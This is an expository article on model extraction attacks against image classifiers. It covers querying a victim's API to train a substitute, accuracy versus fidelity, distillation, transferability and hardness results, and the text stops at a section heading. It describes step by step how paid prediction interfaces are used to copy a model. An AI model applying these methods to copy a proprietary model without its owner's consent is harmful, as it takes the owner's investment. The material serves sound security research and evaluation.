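# What counts as success in model extraction: accuracy, fidelity and the victim as a labelling oracle

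## How a model is copied through its answers

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is an attack on a machine learning model that its owner keeps secret but lets other people use. The attacker cannot look inside the model, but can send it inputs, read its outputs and, with enough of them, build a second model that behaves roughly like the first. The model under attack is called the victim model, and the copy is called the substitute model. Researchers have never agreed on either name. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, lists "mentor model" and "secret model" among the alternatives for the victim, and "copycat", "knockoff" and "clone" among those for the substitute.

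The attack matters because a good model is expensive to build. Its owner has to collect data, pay people to label it, find settings that work and pay for computing time. The usual argument is that someone who could get the same model by querying it would skip most of this.

### What a classifier returns

A classifier is a model that assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. Image classifiers are the most common victims in the literature. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) covers 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, and 47 of them attack image classifiers. A standard test case is CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Every photograph has a true label, which is the class the dataset's makers recorded as correct.

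A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to label photographs, researchers feed it a photograph, compare its output with the true label, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeat with the next photograph. With the CIFAR-10 dataset, they train on 50,000 photographs and test on the other 10,000. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues trained a network this way that gave the true label for 95.75% of the test photographs. This percentage is its task accuracy. This section uses their network as the example victim of an attack.

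For each photograph, the network computes ten raw scores, one per class, and a last step, the softmax, turns them into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The owner decides how much of this to show. An interface that returns a hard label gives only the top class, such as cat. One that returns a soft label gives the whole list, say cat 0.90, dog 0.09, frog 0.01 and almost nothing for the other seven. Other interfaces return something in between, such as the top class with its probability, or the five most likely classes with theirs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) states the common view that richer outputs reduce the number of queries needed for extraction because each query yields more information, though hard labels can still be enough for an attacker who can make more queries.

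Customers usually pay to use the interface. The owner, or a cloud company acting for the owner, runs the model on a server and charges a small fee for each query sent over the internet. Customers receive the model's answers, but never its weights or training data. When Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined such services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and BigML, another provider, charged between $0.10 and $5 for the same number, depending on the subscription.

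### The attack, step by step

Suppose the owner of the ten-class classifier sells access to it, and a customer wants a copy. The customer starts by gathering photographs. They don't need labels, because the attack will supply them, but it matters what they show. In-distribution data are the kind of inputs the owner trained the victim on, which here means other small photographs of the same ten sorts of animal and vehicle. Everything else is out-of-distribution, such as house numbers, paintings or squares of random coloured dots. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, concede that the field uses both terms loosely. Oliynyk and colleagues (2025) distinguish four cases: data from the victim's own distribution, data that fit the same problem but come from another source, unrelated data, and no real data at all. An attacker with no real data mounts a data-free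 attack, using only synthetic inputs.

The attacker then sends photographs to the interface, up to a limit called the query budget. Either money or caution determines this limit. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* that each label requires another query, and that a customer who sends too many may attract the owner's attention. The simplest attackers send everything in one batch. Others train a rough substitute early, find the photographs on which it is least certain, and send those next. This method is called active learning, and statisticians and engineers otherwise use it to reduce the need for human labellers.

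The attacker then stores each photograph with the victim's answer. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, call these answers "stolen labels" and discard any true labels that came with the pictures. If the victim labels a cat as a dog, the attacker's dataset records a dog. If the attacker sends a photograph of a violin, the victim has no class for it but still returns one of its ten classes, which also goes into the dataset. Correia-Silva and colleagues relied on this. In one version of their attack, they queried the victim with about 3.4 million photographs from public collections, unrelated to its task, and took only hard labels in return.

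With the dataset complete, the attacker trains the substitute on it in the ordinary way. They pick a network, which need not have the victim's design (and which often comes with weights that somebody has already trained on other pictures), and adjust it until its outputs lie close to the stored answers. The usual measure of closeness for one photograph is the cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k \log s_k$$

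where $v_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $s_k$ is the substitute's. Training searches for the weights that make the total over all stored pairs as small as possible; *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a recent survey, gives essentially this as its formal statement of the attack. With a hard label, $v_k$ is 1 for the class the victim named and 0 for the other nine, so the formula pushes the substitute towards complete certainty that the picture shows a cat. With the soft label above, the smallest value comes when the substitute also outputs 0.90 for cat and 0.09 for dog. The true label appears nowhere in the formula.

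Finally, the attacker tests the substitute on photographs not used in training and counts how often it gives the true label (task accuracy) or the same answer as the victim (fidelity). Jagielski and colleagues ran the whole procedure against their CIFAR-10 victim. They gave the attacker the victim's 50,000 training photographs without the labels and allowed queries on a small part of them. The substitute's task accuracy was 53.35% when trained on 250 answers, 73.47% on 1,000 and 86.51% on 4,000, against the victim's 95.75%. Task accuracy rose to 87.98% with 250 queries and 93.29% with 4,000 when the attacker also trained on the photographs it had not sent to the victim, using MixMatch, a technique that fills in guessed labels for unlabelled pictures.

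These results are strong for so few queries, but the attacker already had the victim's training photographs. The victim supplied only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, acting as a labelling oracle, which is a source of labels for inputs that the attacker already has.

Correia-Silva and colleagues also used their procedure to copy a deployed service, Microsoft's Azure Emotion API, which classified facial expressions. Their copy reached at least 97.3% of the service's performance.

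### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one network on the outputs of another, was in use before attackers adopted it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited an earlier version to Rich Caruana and his collaborators. The most accurate systems Hinton's team could build were very large networks, or groups of networks with averaged predictions, and these took too much computation to run for large numbers of users. So they trained a small network, the student, on the soft labels of the big one, the teacher.

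Soft labels help, they argued, because the wrong answers are informative. A picture of a BMW has only a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot, and a student that learns such ratios learns something about how the teacher generalises. A hard label throws the ratios away. The difficulty is that a confident teacher makes these probabilities so small that they hardly affect the training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every raw score $z$ by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

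$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. At $T = 2$ the earlier soft label of 0.90 for cat, 0.09 for dog and 0.01 for frog becomes roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the resemblance to dogs and frogs now has some influence.

They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when it trained on the true labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20. Then they took every 3 out of the student's training pictures. The student at first did badly on 3s, mostly because it had learned that 3s never occur. Once the researchers raised its built-in tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test without ever having trained on one. (They chose the size of that correction on the test set itself, which flatters the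 figure somewhat.)

Extraction uses this same training step, and *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes distillation as a model-shrinking method that attackers later adapted. An engineer who distils their own company's model has the teacher's weights and raw scores, and usually its training data. An attacker has only what the interface returns, and the model's owner has not agreed to the copying. This limited access rules out some distillation methods. Oliynyk and colleagues count a technique as usable for extraction only if the student learns solely from the teacher's outputs and the teacher's training ends before the student's begins. Sometimes the missing access hardly matters, though. An attacker who sees probabilities but not raw scores can still apply a temperature by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1, as Jagielski and colleagues did in their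 attacks.

Companies that sell access to language models also accept distillation but object when it is done without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate and describes it as routine for a laboratory's own models. Google sells distillation as a cloud service but forbids customers to distil its Gemini models without permission. American security agencies also called the technique legitimate and useful in a September 2026 advisory, covered in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, while accusing Chinese companies of misusing it.

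### Where the field began

A little work on the subject dates from as early as 2005, but the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues dates the main body of it from 2016, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services. Their best-known attack copies a model by solving equations, with hardly any learning. It works on logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight $w$, adds a constant $\beta$, and turns the result into a probability $p$. Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the last step and obtain $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$, a linear equation in $d + 1$ unknowns, so $d + 1$ queries are enough to solve for the model exactly. Models with more classes need a numerical search, but the number of queries still depends on the number of unknowns in a similar way. A ten-class model of handwritten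 digits with 64 inputs has 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and on Amazon's service 650 queries and 70 seconds produced a copy that agreed with the victim on every input they tested. When they used only hard labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. Correia-Silva and colleagues doubted that equation solving could scale to deep networks, given the resources it needed for shallow ones, and most later attackers have trained substitutes instead.

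Some attacks extract a model through the machine that runs it, for example by measuring a chip's power consumption or the time a calculation takes. These side-channel attacks and the theft of a model file from a server are separate subjects, since they require a different kind of access. The remedies differ too. Shafran and colleagues note that careful redesign closes most side channels, whereas extraction through queries should keep working as long as the owner gives customers genuine answers.

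### What "stolen" leaves open

The CIFAR-10 substitute that trained on 4,000 answers, without MixMatch, gave the true label on 86.51% of the test photographs. Whether that counts as a successful extraction depends on the attacker's goal. Shafran and colleagues write that they know of no work on extraction that formally defines success, and Jagielski and Papernot argue that an attacker must settle on a goal before designing a sensible attack. That accuracy might satisfy a customer who wanted to stop paying for labels, but one looking for pictures that fool the victim would want the copy to repeat the victim's mistakes, which task accuracy does not measure. A test on animals and vehicles also does not measure how often the two models agree on house numbers or random dots, where they might disagree most of the time.

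Substitutes that agree closely with the victim can still disagree with each other on many inputs. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) copied a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then made thousands of variants of their substitute by randomly switching off a few of its units. Some variants that still agreed closely with the victim contradicted the original substitute on 8 to 10% of people, and an attacker could have ended up with any of these variants.

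The cost of the attack is just as unclear. At Google's minimum 2016 rate, 4,000 queries would have cost $2, but the attacker also needed 4,000 suitable photographs, which the experimenters supplied for free. The substitute should also be compared with a model the attacker could have trained by paying people to label the same photographs, without querying the victim. If that model is as good as the substitute, it is hard to say what the attacker took. The claim that a model was stolen therefore has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what the copy must do, on which inputs, at what cost and compared with what.

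## The goals an attacker can have and how each is measured

An attacker's motive determines what the copy must do. Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers by two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to use a model that somebody else paid to design and train. An attacker on reconnaissance wants the copy as a tool for a second attack on the victim itself, for example searching for adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer) or membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data). Both are easier with a model whose weights the attacker can read, such as their own copy.

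Tramèr and colleagues gave similar reasons in 2016. Their example of reconnaissance is extracting a spam or malware filter to help an attacker avoid detection. One of their examples of theft is a customer who pays a cloud provider to train a model, then extracts it to avoid paying for each later prediction. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues add a motive that doesn't fit well under either theft or reconnaissance. An attacker may want only the network's design, to build a better model for some other task.

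Jagielski and Papernot measure a thief's success by task accuracy and that of an attacker on reconnaissance by fidelity. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) uses the same pairing.

### From identical weights to equal accuracy

Jagielski and colleagues describe four goals, from strictest to loosest. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the victim's output on an input $x$, and $g(x)$ is the substitute's.

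The strictest goal is exact extraction, where the copy has the victim's architecture and every one of its weights. Jagielski and colleagues bring it up mainly to dismiss it, because for many neural networks no amount of querying can achieve it. Many networks consist largely of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. The next layer multiplies what comes out by an outgoing weight $u$, so the neuron's contribution is

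$$u \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Now multiply $w$ and $b$ by any positive number $c$, and divide $u$ by $c$. A positive factor can move outside the maximum, where it cancels:

$$\frac{u}{c} \cdot \max(0,\; c\,(w \cdot x + b)) = \frac{u}{c} \cdot c \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b) = u \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

Take a neuron with one input, where $w = 2$, $b = 1$ and $u = 3$. On the input 4 it contributes 3 × 9 = 27. With $c = 10$ the numbers become 20, 10 and 0.3, and the contribution is 0.3 × 90, which is 27 again. The same holds for every input, so no query can tell the two networks apart. An attacker also cannot tell in what order the neurons of a layer stand, or whether the layer contains a dead neuron that never contributes anything. (Ordinary logistic regression has no hidden neurons to rescale, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could recover its weights exactly.)

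The most an attacker can get from outputs is therefore some member of the family of networks that behave exactly like the victim. This is functional equivalence:

$$g(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs, including those that no customer would ever send. Some attacks that recover weights directly aim at this goal. Nobody can confirm it by testing. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible photographs has more than 7,000 digits. Having both sets of weights does not solve the problem either: Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Anyone who claims functional equivalence has to argue from how the attack works, with test results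 only as support.

Fidelity is the practical substitute for this goal. It limits the comparison to inputs of a chosen kind:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\,\text{sim}(g(x), f(x))\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_F$ is the test distribution, from which the tester draws inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. The function sim scores how similar two outputs are. Jagielski and colleagues use the simplest one, label agreement, which is 1 if both models rank the same class first and 0 otherwise. Fidelity on $N$ test inputs is then the number of matching labels divided by $N$.

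Task accuracy, the loosest goal, replaces the victim's answer with the true label $y$:

$$\text{task accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_A}\left[\,\arg\max g(x) = y\,\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_A$ is the source of inputs with their true labels, and $\arg\max g(x)$ is the class to which the substitute gives the highest probability. The victim does not appear in this formula, so a substitute can meet the goal by being as accurate as the victim, or more accurate, without reproducing its predictions.

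Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the differences with a drawing of red crosses and blue dots, which a victim model classifies with a straight line. The victim's line leaves two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A second line runs at a slightly different angle but leaves every point on the same side as the victim's line. It has perfect fidelity on those points, but the two models are not functionally equivalent, because they would classify a new point in the narrow wedge between the lines differently. A third line separates the crosses from the dots without error, so its task accuracy is perfect. Its fidelity is lower because it disagrees with the victim on the four points the victim misclassified.

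### Which inputs, and how similar

The choice of test distribution and similarity function can greatly change the measured fidelity. Tramèr and colleagues therefore reported two error rates for each copy. Test error is how often the copy and the victim disagree on inputs like the victim's training data. Uniform error is how often they disagree on inputs drawn uniformly at random from everything the model accepts, and 10,000 such inputs were enough for a stable estimate with the models they studied. Subtracting either error from one gives a measure of fidelity, but for a model trained on photographs the two would measure very different things, because an image drawn uniformly at random looks like static.

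An attacker who plans to serve ordinary customers with the copied model doesn't need to test it on random noise. For membership inference, Jagielski and colleagues recommend testing on natural data, including unusual examples. An attacker who plans to craft adversarial examples should test on altered images, since the later attack will use them.

Fidelity has the practical advantage of needing no true labels, so a tester can measure it on any inputs, as the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues points out. An attacker can check their own copy this way, using one query per test input, but the result may mislead them. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) found that attackers whose data were simpler than the victim's training data tended to overestimate how well their attack had worked, while those with more complex data tended to underestimate it.

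As for similarity, label agreement ignores everything below the top class. Suppose the victim returns cat 0.90, dog 0.09 and frog 0.01, and the substitute returns cat 0.60, dog 0.30 and frog 0.10. Both answer "cat", so the fidelity on this picture is perfect. Tramèr and colleagues also compared probabilities directly, with the total variation distance,

$$d(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |p_k - q_k|$$

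where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the two models' probabilities for class $k$. For the cat picture this is half of 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.09, or 0.30, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference hardly matters to a thief who needs only the label. It matters for membership inference, which works better when the copy reproduces the victim's confidence closely.

Because fidelity is an average, it also does not show which people get different answers. The closest variants that Baltz and colleagues made of their income model each differed from the original substitute on at most about 10% of people, but not always the same people. Ambiguity, which they define as the share of people on whom at least one variant differs from the original, ranged from 20% to 74%, depending on the attack and the size of the random changes. It is better read as a warning than as an error rate, because adding variants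 can raise it but never lower it, and Baltz and colleagues drew 5,000 for each setting.

### Two copies of one victim

Suppose a victim gives the true label on 90 of 100 test images and has two substitutes, Copy A and Copy B. Copy A gives the victim's answer on every image. Copy B gives the true label on 97 images, including all 90 that the victim gets right. On the other three, it gives the same wrong label as the victim twice and a different wrong label once.

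| Images | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Victim and copy both right | 90 | 90 |
| Victim wrong, copy right | 0 | 7 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0 | 1 |
| **Task accuracy** | **90%** | **97%** |
| **Fidelity** | **100%** | **92%** |

A thief who wants to sell a classification service would choose copy B because it is more accurate. An attacker doing reconnaissance would choose copy A. If the victim misclassifies a certain kind of truck as a car, copy A does too, so the attacker can study the mistake there. Copy B lacks seven of the ten weaknesses this attacker was looking for. The two goals conflict when the victim is imperfect, because no copy can then score 100% on both accuracy and fidelity.

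The two measures differ only through the victim's errors. When the copy repeats one of the victim's wrong answers, fidelity rises and accuracy does not. When the copy gives the true label where the victim fails, accuracy rises and fidelity does not. So fidelity minus accuracy equals the share of errors the copy repeats minus the share it corrects, which is 10 points for copy A and 2 − 7 = −5 points for copy B. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues separate these effects with a third measure, joint accuracy, the share of inputs on which both models give the true label:

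$$\text{joint accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max f(x_i) = \arg\max g(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. Joint accuracy is 90% for both copies. Subtracting it from fidelity leaves the repeated errors, which are 10 images for copy A and two for copy B. An attacker on reconnaissance most needs the substitute to repeat the victim's errors, but substitutes usually fail to do so. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers in 180 ways each and found that the substitutes reproduced the victims' correct answers much better than their mistakes.

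Most experiments do not report enough to make this distinction. Of the 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers in the same work's table, 26 report accuracy but not fidelity.

### Transferability

For an attacker who wants to fool the victim, there is a more direct test. They make adversarial examples for the substitute, whose weights they know, and count how many also work on the victim. This is transferability:

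$$\text{transferability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max f(x_i') \neq \arg\max f(x_i)\right]$$

Each $x_i$ is an ordinary image, and $x_i'$ is a slightly altered version that has already changed the substitute's answer. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues starts only from images that both models classify correctly, so that the victim's ordinary mistakes do not inflate the count. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same idea under the name "attack success rate".

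High fidelity on ordinary images does not guarantee high transferability. Copy A matches the victim on 100 ordinary photographs, but the boundaries where each model's answer switches from one class to another can still differ on other images. Adversarial examples lie close to these boundaries, so one that fools Copy A may not fool the victim.

Published transferability scores are also hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, by Oliynyk and colleagues, collects the settings of 12 papers that reported such scores. Most of these papers used one of two standard methods for making adversarial examples, but the largest change they allowed to a pixel ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 on the usual scale, where 0 is darkest and 1 is brightest. A change of 0.01 is invisible, while one of 0.90 can turn black nearly white. Larger changes generally transfer more easily, so a higher score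 may come from larger changes rather than a better copy. The paper concludes that nobody should rank attacks by the published scores.

### Why good models agree anyway

Fidelity sounds like a measure of copying, but a large part of it follows from accuracy alone. Call the victim's task accuracy $a_v$ and the substitute's $a_s$, both measured on the same test inputs. The victim is wrong on a share $1 - a_v$ of them. Even if the substitute is right on all of those, the rest of its right answers, a share of $a_s - (1 - a_v)$, must fall where the victim is right too, and there the two models give the same answer. This sets a minimum. For the maximum, the more accurate model must be right on at least a share $|a_v - a_s|$ of the inputs where the other is wrong, and there they disagree. Together,

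$$a_v + a_s - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a_v - a_s|$$

Copy B's fidelity must lie between 87% and 93%, and at 92% it is close to the upper limit. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) derived almost the same limits in *Beyond accuracy* to compare human and machine vision. They count any two wrong answers as agreement, even "dog" and "frog", so their minimum is higher than the minimum for fidelity when two models are mostly wrong.

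The upper limit helps attackers, who usually have no true labels with which to measure accuracy. It implies that the substitute's accuracy differs from the victim's by at most $1 - \text{fidelity}$. A substitute with 99% fidelity is therefore at most one percentage point less accurate than its victim on the inputs tested.

The lower limit undermines fidelity as evidence of theft. For the CIFAR-10 victim (95.75% task accuracy) and its plain 4,000-query substitute (86.51%), fidelity had to lie between about 82.3% and 90.8%, and Jagielski and colleagues measured 87.37%. If a rival collected and labelled their own photographs, never queried the victim, and trained a network that also reached 95.75%, the two networks would have to agree on at least 91.5% of the test photographs. The rival's model would therefore match the victim more often than the stolen one does.

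The same reasoning applies to commercial services. Zhao and colleagues copied Clarifai's service for sorting images into safe and unsafe for work, and reported a fidelity of 95.1%. If the service was right on 97.5% of their test images, any other model with the same accuracy on those images would agree with it on at least 95% of them. Zhao and colleagues define an attack as successful if it reaches a fidelity of $t$ within $q$ queries, but $t$ means little without the accuracies of both the service and the copy.

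In practice, separately developed models agree far more than the minimum. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large public set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their average accuracy was 75.6%. If the models made their mistakes independently, two of them would be right together or wrong together on 62% of the images on average. The measured average over all 2,145 pairs was 85%. Both figures count two different wrong answers as agreement, so the fidelity would be lower. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) reports that in every pair from the same collection of models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on fewer than 9% of the images, so photographs that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the others.

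An obvious remedy is to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues do this with a score they call error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = a_v a_s + (1 - a_v)(1 - a_s)$$

where $c_{obs}$ is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share to expect from models with independent errors. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that the two models fail on exactly the same inputs. Copy A scores 1. For copy B, $c_{obs}$ is 0.93 and $c_{exp}$ is 0.876, which gives about 0.44.

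That score makes copy B look only moderately similar, but 0.44 is the highest that any model with 97% accuracy could reach against this victim. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that a gap between the two models' accuracies caps the score, however similar they are otherwise. Another correction, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the models' probabilities. Its estimate of chance agreement assumes that a mistaken model is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers. Real classifiers confuse cats with dogs much more often than with trucks, so two unrelated models can make the same mistakes more often than this estimate predicts.

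Even after a perfect correction for accuracy, models can agree more than chance predicts without one being a copy of another. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 standard networks on altered pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes, and found that the networks' errors were more consistent with each other than people's errors were with other people's. None of these networks was a copy of another, though all had trained on ImageNet. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. On one of its datasets, when two models were both wrong, they would have given the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, and every pair exceeded that rate. Agreement on wrong answers was higher for more accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

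Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because any two competent models agree on many correct answers. But two good models also share some mistakes even when neither is a copy of the other. A fidelity score is therefore informative only when compared with how often the victim agrees with a comparable model trained without the victim's answers.

### Outputs that are not class labels

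*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* lists attacks on victims that are not classifiers, such as encoders, object detectors, recommendation systems and text models. Oliynyk and colleagues found this work too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. The definitions above still apply to these victims if the tester chooses a suitable similarity function, but Jagielski and colleagues left the choice of function for outputs other than labels to later research.

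An encoder turns an input into a long list of numbers that other programs use for tasks such as searching or sorting. Two encoders will almost never produce identical lists, so label agreement has no direct equivalent. A tester can instead measure the distance between the lists, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with probabilities. This distance suits reconnaissance better than theft, because a copy that returned the same numbers in a different order would be just as useful to a thief but would measure as very far from the original. To measure what a thief gains, the tester can train a small classifier on each encoder's lists and compare the two classifiers' task accuracy.

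A text can have many correct translations, so researchers often score a translation with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words it shares with a reference translation. The score serves as a measure of task accuracy if a human translator wrote the reference, and of fidelity if the victim produced it. Image generators involve randomness, so the same request can produce a different picture each time. A victim would often fail to match its own earlier output, so the tester has to compare large sets of pictures instead of single ones.

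For such models, high accuracy also no longer guarantees a minimum level of agreement. That guarantee depended on every input having one right answer, so that two models that were both right had to agree. Two excellent translators can render a paragraph with hardly a phrase in common, so when a suspected copy keeps choosing the victim's wording, the match is harder to explain by quality alone than it would be for a classifier.

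## How closely a copy can match its victim

Fidelity is harder to achieve than accuracy, but the difficulty comes in the last few percent and may not show in lower scores. The plain CIFAR-10 substitute that Jagielski and colleagues trained on 4,000 answers, for example, scored slightly higher on fidelity than on accuracy. Right answers follow patterns that any good training method can find, and an attacker can get help with them from public photographs, pre-trained weights or human annotators. A substitute can therefore become as accurate as its victim, or more so. But many of the victim's mistakes depend on chance details of its training, and the attacker can learn those mistakes only from the victim's answers.

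### Training twice gives two different models

A network's weights start as random numbers, and the training pictures come in random order. Even the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations can give slightly different results from one run to the next.

Jagielski and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes, to test how much these accidents matter. They labelled a set of pictures with a victim model, repeatedly trained substitutes on those labels, and counted how often the resulting models agreed. In some runs they fixed the starting weights, the order of the data, or both.

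| What the runs had in common | Test pictures | Adversarial examples | Random dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Data order only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Fixing both sources of randomness left only the variation in the GPUs, but agreement on test pictures rose by just 0.3 points. The models were right on about 90% of these pictures, so any two of them had to agree on at least 80%. Most of the disagreement was on unusual pictures. On roughly the half of the test set that was most typical of its class, nearly all of the 90 models gave the same answer. Agreement was much lower on adversarial examples and random dots, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to use the copy to craft adversarial examples.

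The fidelity limit of about 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues report, even for an attacker with the victim's exact training set, applies only to one kind of network and one way of training it. In preliminary tests on the same dataset, they reached 95%, and 96.5% when the attacker could also see how the victim's output responded to small changes in each input. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, one of their substitutes reached 97.61%.

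### What the hardness proofs rule out

The same paper gives three theoretical reasons why copying can be hard. The first is that achieving functional equivalence can take an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct a network that outputs zero everywhere except in one tiny region, where each of $k$ input numbers must have a particular value. If every number can take $p$ values, the region could be in $p^k$ places, and a query that returns zero rules out only one of them. Pixels have 256 possible values, so with $k = 10$ the attacker may need more than $10^{24}$ queries, even though no layer of the network has more than 30 neurons. Yet a copy that always output zero would have almost perfect fidelity on random inputs.

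The proof that testing whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard uses a network whose output differs from zero only if some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given total. Checking whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero means solving this subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

The third result comes from earlier work on random networks. It applies to learning methods that use their data only through noisy averages, as ordinary training does when it adjusts the weights by the average correction over a batch of examples. To copy a deep network with random weights, such methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

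These results rule out a method that copies every network efficiently, so an attack can guarantee functional equivalence only under some assumption about its victim. They don't show that a typical trained classifier is hard to copy, because the network with the hidden region was built to be hard to copy, and trained networks have weights that are far from random.

### Mistakes are harder to copy than right answers

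In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured which of a victim's answers a substitute learns. Their three CIFAR-10 victims were a SimpleNet network with about 5 million weights and a task accuracy of 91.76%, and two ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million weights each and accuracies of 93.61% and 97.14%. The more accurate ResNet-34 had been pretrained on ImageNet. They attacked each victim 180 times, once for each combination of three substitute designs, three sources of pictures, five query budgets from 1,000 to 45,000, and four ways of choosing which pictures to send. The victims returned only hard labels.

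Joint accuracy, the share of test images that both models get right, makes it possible to measure separately how often the substitute matches the victim's right answers and its mistakes. Dividing joint accuracy by the victim's accuracy gives the share of right answers that the substitute reproduces. Subtracting joint accuracy from fidelity and dividing the result by the victim's error rate gives the share of mistakes that it repeats. A SimpleNet substitute trained on 45,000 of the SimpleNet victim's own training pictures reproduced 94.83% of the victim's right answers but only 43.57% of its mistakes. ResNet-34 substitutes trained on the same pictures reproduced 98.44% of the right answers and 21.13% of the mistakes of the first ResNet-34 victim, and 98.18% of the right answers and 51.40% of the mistakes of the second.

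Even these low figures for mistakes probably overstate what the substitutes learned from the victims, since separately trained models share some errors anyway.

A stronger substitute can repeat fewer mistakes. When Oliynyk and colleagues attacked the SimpleNet victim with a ResNet-34 that had started from ImageNet weights, the substitute reached a task accuracy of 96.29%, well above the victim's 91.76%. Its fidelity was 91.95%. Their percentages translate into these numbers of test images:

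| Outcome | Images out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Both right | 9,035 |
| Victim right, substitute wrong | 141 |
| Victim wrong, substitute right | 594 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 160 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 70 |

The substitute correctly classified 594 of the 824 inputs that the victim got wrong, and repeated the victim's mistake on 160 (19%). This makes it useful to an attacker who wants to steal an accurate model, but a poor stand-in for studying the victim before attacking it.

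One likely reason is that the attacker's queries were the victim's own training pictures. A trained network usually labels these correctly, so the stolen labels contained few mistakes for the substitute to copy. Two other attacks on this victim fit this explanation. A smaller ResNet-18 substitute repeated about 23% of the victim's mistakes after training on those pictures, and about 43% after training on the same number from a different collection. However, it was also less accurate in the second case, so more of its own errors could coincide with the victim's.

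### Does the victim's accuracy limit fidelity?

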